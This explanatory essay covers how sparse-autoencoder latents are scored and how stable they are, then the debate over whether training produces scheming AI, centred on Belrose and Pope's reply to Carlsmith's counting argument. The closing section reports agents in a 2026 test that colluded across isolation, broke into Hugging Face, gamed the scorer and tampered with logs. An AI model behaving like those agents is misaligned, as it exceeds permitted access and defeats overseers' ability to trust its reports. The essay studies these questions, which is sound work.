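The scorer gets four out of five right, for a score of 0.8. Its one mistake suggests that the latent responds to "toast" in any sense and that the explanation is therefore too narrow. A real score averages many such rounds, usually over 100 passages that activate the latent and 100 that don't. In a variant called fuzzing, particular tokens are marked and the scorer judges whether the explanation fits them.

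These methods test whether an explanation predicts when a latent is active, but some latents are easier to understand by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one that made the model produce words about reputation, though the passages that activated it had no simple pattern. For such latents they use intervention scoring. They strengthen the latent while the model writes, then measure how much higher the scorer's log-probability for the explanation is given the altered text than given normal text. A rise from −9 to −6.5 (again, invented numbers) would give a score of 2.5. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so a latent may be meaningful even if the explanation of its inputs is poor.

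Explanations for a 131,000-latent autoencoder on Google's Gemma 2 9B had a median fuzzing score of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for the model's most active neurons and 0.51 for explanations assigned at random. Fuzzing agreed with human ratings better than the other methods did, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

Later work gives reasons to be careful with such scores. Heap and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and got scores similar to those for trained models. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) identifies a problem in fuzzing data stored on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing latents. The passages for one set of GPT-2 latents were cropped so that the strongest activation always fell on the ninth token. A rule that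 ignores the explanation and answers yes whenever that token is marked gets almost every item right. This flaw comes from how the passages were prepared and should be fixable. The result for random models is harder to address, because it means a latent can have a convincing explanation without reflecting anything the model has learned.

### Scoring a latent without an explanation

A clear latent can also get a low score because its explanation is bad. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, leave the explanation out. The evaluator sees four passages that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. On 56 latents from a small language model, human accuracy averaged 65%, compared with 20% for guessing. It was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for about one in seven. The human evaluators were Paulo and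 Belrose, so the sample is small and not independent. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs.

They conclude that a latent can be interpretable even if nobody can sum it up in a sentence. They also found that what a latent responds to often changes with how active it is, so most of these latents do not simply turn on or off for a single concept. Given four passages that activated a latent strongly and one that activated it weakly, a language model could pick out the weak one up to 51% of the time.

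This strengthens the case for treating latents as useful categories, but not as the model's own units, because a person can recognise a pattern that the model never uses. A more demanding test is to replace the latents' values with values predicted from their explanations and see whether the model still works. Paulo and Belrose tried this in earlier work, with mostly negative results.

### Different starting points, different latents

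If a model had one true set of features and autoencoders found it, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They paired latents across the two autoencoders to maximize overall similarity, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

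Only 30% of latents were shared for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, and 42% for the smaller Pythia 160M, with about 32,000. Even with nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87, yet its closest match in another run was almost unrelated. A single run therefore misses features that a person would find clear.

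Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations rather than a list of the features the model really uses. That seems right for the large TopK autoencoders they studied, though the amount of disagreement depends on the design. Overlap fell as they added latents or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93.3% agreement for an autoencoder with 15 latents. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that larger autoencoders can also be consistent if designed suitably, and report a score of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on language models. That score is an average correlation between matched latents, so it can't be compared directly with the 30%, which is a share above a cut-off.

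Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the best reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 latents, and counted how often each latent reappeared. About 52% appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Removing stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation.

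Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents from different runs lie in much the same region of activation space, even though their individual directions differ. On this account, different runs often find the same structure but divide it up differently, just as a plane can be described by different pairs of axes, with no single correct pair. To check that this could happen, they made artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly on every run, but a given latent in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

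This is a good answer to the worry that unstable latents are just noise, and it suggests treating groups of latents, or the space they span, as the unit in those regions. It doesn't restore the idea of a single true list, though. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way, and in their main setting about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens of training. Stability also doesn't prove that a latent is one of the model's own units, because an autoencoder could make the same mistake on every run, but it is a useful check that explanation scores don't provide. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the autoencoder training on a GPT-2 with random weights, the explanations could still score well, but the stable latents largely disappeared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends that researchers report stability alongside reconstruction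 loss.

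## Belrose's views on how networks learn and on AI risk

Belrose expects AI systems to be much better aligned with people than many safety researchers fear. She bases this view partly on the claim that training favours simple patterns and so is unlikely to produce a model with a hidden plan of its own.

In an EA Forum debate over pausing AI development, apparently in 2023, Belrose put the existential risk from technical alignment failures at 1–2%. Belrose argued that developers are trying hard to align AI systems, and that nearly all the training data come from people and so carry human values. Robert Wright interviewed Belrose on 16 January 2024 for NonZero Newsletter's *Inside the Mind of AI*, and they began with Belrose's low score on an "AI doomer test".

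Six weeks later, on 27 February 2024, Belrose and Quintin Pope, a researcher at Oregon State University, published the essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI systems at "perhaps 0.1% or less". That is far below the earlier 1–2%, but it covers only one way for alignment to fail, so it doesn't necessarily show a change of mind.

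Belrose was still making this case in *Nora Belrose*, a two-and-a-half-hour interview released by the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk on 17 November 2024. In another conversation with Wright, Belrose said that AI might take Belrose's own job within two years. Belrose can make this forecast about AI's abilities without expecting AI to scheme. NonZero Newsletter dates the recording to February 2024, but the topics, which include chain-of-thought reasoning and AI's "latest acceleration", suggest 2025.

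### The counting argument for scheming

A model is scheming if it performs well in training as a way of gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs. Joe Carlsmith, a safety researcher, examined the reasons for expecting this in *Scheming AIs* (2023). The counting argument starts from a capable model that has goals, can plan ahead and understands that it is in training. It then runs as follows:

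1. Suppose the model wants something beyond the current training episode, such as a particular state of the world in ten years. It has a reason to get high reward now, so that training leaves its goal alone and people deploy it.
2. Almost any long-term goal gives it this reason, whether the model wants to prove theorems or to build telescopes.
3. A model that gets high reward without scheming needs a much more specific goal, such as doing what its trainers want.
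4. So many more goals lead to scheming than to honest good performance.
5. Other things being equal, training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith preferred a weaker version, which he called hazy. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is reason to think training avoids them. He admitted that this was "not especially principled". He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model trained on long real-world tasks with the standard methods of the time.

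### The same argument applied to memorising

Belrose and Pope answer with a parallel argument whose conclusion is plainly false. Far more functions memorise the training data than generalise from it, because a function that only memorises can give any output on new data, while one that generalises must give the right outputs. By this reasoning, training should almost always produce networks that fail on new data.

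Their example is the addition of two four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 possible questions, counting numbers with leading zeros, and 19,999 possible answers. If the training set has 992 questions, the number of functions that get all of them right is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561.

A function picked at random from these would do no better than chance on new questions, getting about 5,000 of the remaining 100 million right. But real networks trained on this task generalise. Wider networks usually do better, although by this reasoning they should do worse because they can represent more functions.

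Networks can fail in this way. Tom Goldstein and colleagues "poisoned" some networks by rewarding them for doing badly on a separate set of examples. These networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Many had weights close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds, so ordinary training must be strongly biased toward networks that do well on new data, and a count of functions leaves out this bias.

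Both counting arguments rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability unless we have a reason to favour some of them. But the answer depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. Half the cubes have sides under 1 cm if all lengths are equally likely, but only an eighth do if all volumes are equally likely, because a 1 cm cube has an eighth of the volume of a 2 cm cube. The principle works for dice only because people make them so that each face is equally likely to come up.

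The philosopher Michael Huemer would keep the principle but apply it only to the variables that explain the others. If an AI's goals explain its behaviour, it might then be legitimate to count goals but not behaviours, and the argument for scheming would still work even though the one for memorising would not. Belrose and Pope reply that this assumes goal realism, the view that a model has a definite inner goal that comes before its behaviour and drives it. In the usual version, one part of the model holds the goal and a separate part pursues whatever goal is there. The second part would need knowledge useful for every possible goal, which would take a lot of resources, so Belrose and Pope doubt that training would build it. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that a model learns many habits suited to different situations and that people find it convenient to describe some of these habits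 as pursuing a goal.

Even an explicit inner objective might not govern what a system does. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner that gets surgical plans from a language model and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Given enough plans to choose from, the planner would find ones that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. It would not start blackmailing administrators to prevent lawsuits.

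Belrose later explained that the section on goals is a fallback, which readers who already reject the principle of indifference can ignore. Belrose also accepted that some AIs will be well described as having goals. This makes goal realism less important than the essay suggests, because if a long-term goal accurately predicts what a model does, the model could scheme whether or not the goal is "real".

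### Counting networks instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, objected in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the argument about memorising should count settings of a network's weights instead of functions. Training chooses the weights, and many settings can give the same function. A simple function constrains fewer of the weights, so more settings implement it.

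Suppose a network were a string of 100 bits. If a rule for addition takes up 30 bits, the other 70 can be anything, so 2^70 strings implement the rule. If memorising the training set takes 60 bits, only 2^40 strings do it. Those 2^40 strings might all behave differently on new questions, which would make each a different function, while the rule is only one function. But about a billion times more strings implement the rule than memorise the training set.

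A count over weights therefore predicts that networks will generalise, so the example of memorising no longer refutes it. But such a count might still favour schemers. In a comment posted after GPT-5 came out, one reader of the essay argued that every goal fits the training data equally well, since a capable schemer would give the right answers whatever its goal. The reader added that a specification that leaves the goal to chance is shorter than one that names a particular goal, such as helpfulness. The reader conceded that deception takes extra computation, because the model must track both the truth and its cover story, but thought this might matter very little.

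Belrose replied to Hubinger in comments collected on the Alignment Forum page *Nora Belrose*. Belrose had understood the argument to be about functions, and thought Carlsmith had too. Hubinger's version borrowed from a theory of idealised computer programs that Belrose considered irrelevant to deep learning. Belrose wrote that the claim that there are "lots of ways" to scheme means that scheming networks have a high measure, which is a large total weight under some stated way of weighting networks. Belrose called this "an empirical claim that we can actually debate".

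Belrose proposed starting from the functions that networks compute when their weights are random. These tend to be low-frequency functions, whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs do. Belrose thinks this "cuts against scheming", because a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle sign that it could get away with it. But useful language models already react sharply to small changes, such as a "not" in a question, and Mallen and colleagues trained their quirky models to change their answers in response to a single name. A bias toward low-frequency functions therefore doesn't rule out such a switch, though the quirky models aren't evidence that a model would develop one unprompted.

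Belrose is right that nobody has shown that counting possible weight settings favours schemers, but an estimate as low as 0.1% for scheming needs more support than that. If counting is uninformative, it gives no reason to think scheming is unlikely either. The fact that networks generalise also gives no reason to think so, since a competent schemer would answer new questions correctly too.

Another reader of the essay pointed to a more encouraging experiment. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The program learned to run right instead of looking for the coin, but moving the coin in about 2 per cent of the training games fixed this. The program, which was far too simple to scheme, had learned the wrong goal, but one close to the intended goal and easy to correct.

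### Simple statistics first

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested one sense in which networks prefer simple patterns, the hypothesis that they learn to use simple statistics of their data before complex ones. For a set of images, the simplest statistics are the mean value of each pixel and the covariance of each pair of pixels, which measures how the two vary together. More complex statistics involve three or more pixels at once.

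The team trained image classifiers on ordinary pictures and tested them during training on altered or artificial ones. A network that relies only on the mean and covariance should classify pictures of class A as class B if they are given class B's mean and covariance. It should also do no worse on images that have the right mean and covariance but are otherwise random.

For the first test, the team altered the images with the map that changes them least. For a single pixel, it would be

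x → (σ_B / σ_A)(x − μ_A) + μ_B,

where μ and σ are the pixel's mean and standard deviation in each class. The full version treats all the pixels together and uses their covariance matrices. For the second test, they drew images from a normal distribution with the right mean and covariance, which is the most random distribution that has them.

On the CIFAR-10 images, which have ten classes, the ConvNeXt V2 network assigned over 40% of the altered pictures to the new class after about 1,000 of its 65,000 training steps. Guessing would give 10%, and a network that ignored the change would stick with the original class and score even lower. Accuracy on artificial images that matched only the pixel averages peaked earlier and at a lower level than accuracy on images that also matched the covariance. Later in training, the networks relied less on these statistics, and their accuracy on such images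 often fell below 10%.

For text, the team proved that the equivalent statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, pairs of tokens and longer combinations. They generated sequences with the right frequencies and tested the Pythia models on them at many points in training. On sequences that matched only single-token or pair frequencies, the loss reached a low after 64 to 256 training steps, rose until about step 1,000 and then fell again. The second fall probably came from in-context learning, in which a model picks up patterns from the text it is given. By then, the largest model predicted later tokens in a sequence better than earlier ones.

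This is good evidence that networks learn simple statistics first, but it also shows that they later learn more complex ones. Learning simple things first might delay scheming without preventing it.

### The chance of drawing a trained network at random

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured something much closer to Hubinger's count over weights. They estimated how likely a network with weights drawn at random, as they are before training, is to behave like a given trained network.

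They call this probability the network's local volume. Let θ be the trained weights. The region they measure contains every other setting θ′ for which the average divergence between the two networks' predictions,

E_x[KL(f(x; θ) ‖ f(x; θ′))],

stays below a small threshold all along the straight line from θ to θ′. The threshold was usually 0.01 nats.

To estimate the volume, they pick random directions from θ and measure how far they can go in each before crossing the threshold. If every setting of the weights were equally likely, the volume would be proportional to the average of r^n, where r is that distance and n is the number of weights. With three million weights, a direction in which r is 1% larger contributes about 10^13,000 times as much. A few directions with very large r therefore dominate the average, and a random sample almost always misses them. To improve the estimate, Scherlis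 and Belrose sample more often from directions in which the network's behaviour changes slowly, then correct for the uneven sampling.

They estimated the probability for Pythia 31M, a small language model, at about one in 10^360,000,000. The volume shrank during training, as they expected, because a network that has learned more takes more information to specify.

They also compared an ordinary image classifier with one poisoned by Goldstein's method. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training but ended with the smaller one after it began to overfit. The difference was visible even on clean training images, where the two networks behave alike. Scherlis and Belrose don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes, though the comparison gave the same result with and without their improvement.

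They consider the results broadly consistent with the "volume hypothesis", which holds that networks generalise mainly because simple functions take up more of the space of possible weights, and training tends to land in the larger regions. If the hypothesis is right, Hubinger's correction is sound, and a count can help predict what training will find as long as it counts possible weights.

No one yet knows whether schemers or honest models take up more of that space. Scherlis and Belrose had no schemer to measure, and a poisoned network is a poor substitute because it fails on ordinary new images, where a schemer would do well. Schemers might take up less volume because deception needs extra machinery, or more because many different goals could lead a model to scheme. Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates will eventually help detect scheming.

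### Misbehaviour without a hidden long-term goal

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that the agents found a universal cheat for the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats and tried to tamper with logs. According to METR, the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked.

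Models do misbehave, seriously and in concert, which counts against some of Belrose's optimism. In the EA Forum comments, Belrose expected language models to generalise "pretty well to unseen domains" and future AIs to be much more aligned than humans. When a critic suggested that training might reward scheming, Belrose saw no need to address this without a concrete proposal. A fairly concrete proposal now exists for how training could reward misbehaviour more broadly. If training rewards high scores, and cheating sometimes earns them, a model can learn to cheat.

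The incident is poor evidence for the counting argument, which predicts a model that has one of a vast number of long-term goals and behaves well until it can safely act on that goal. These agents seem to have had a much more immediate goal, and they misbehaved during the test. Carlsmith similarly argues in *Scheming AIs* that a model that cares only about reward in the current episode may deceive people, or even try to escape, without being a schemer in his sense. The incident doesn't refute the counting argument either, since a successful schemer would have kept its goal hidden.

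Researchers would have to trace a model's motives back to its training to tell these explanations apart. The Decoder reported that METR urged AI companies to do this for their most serious incidents after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, ideally with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work.
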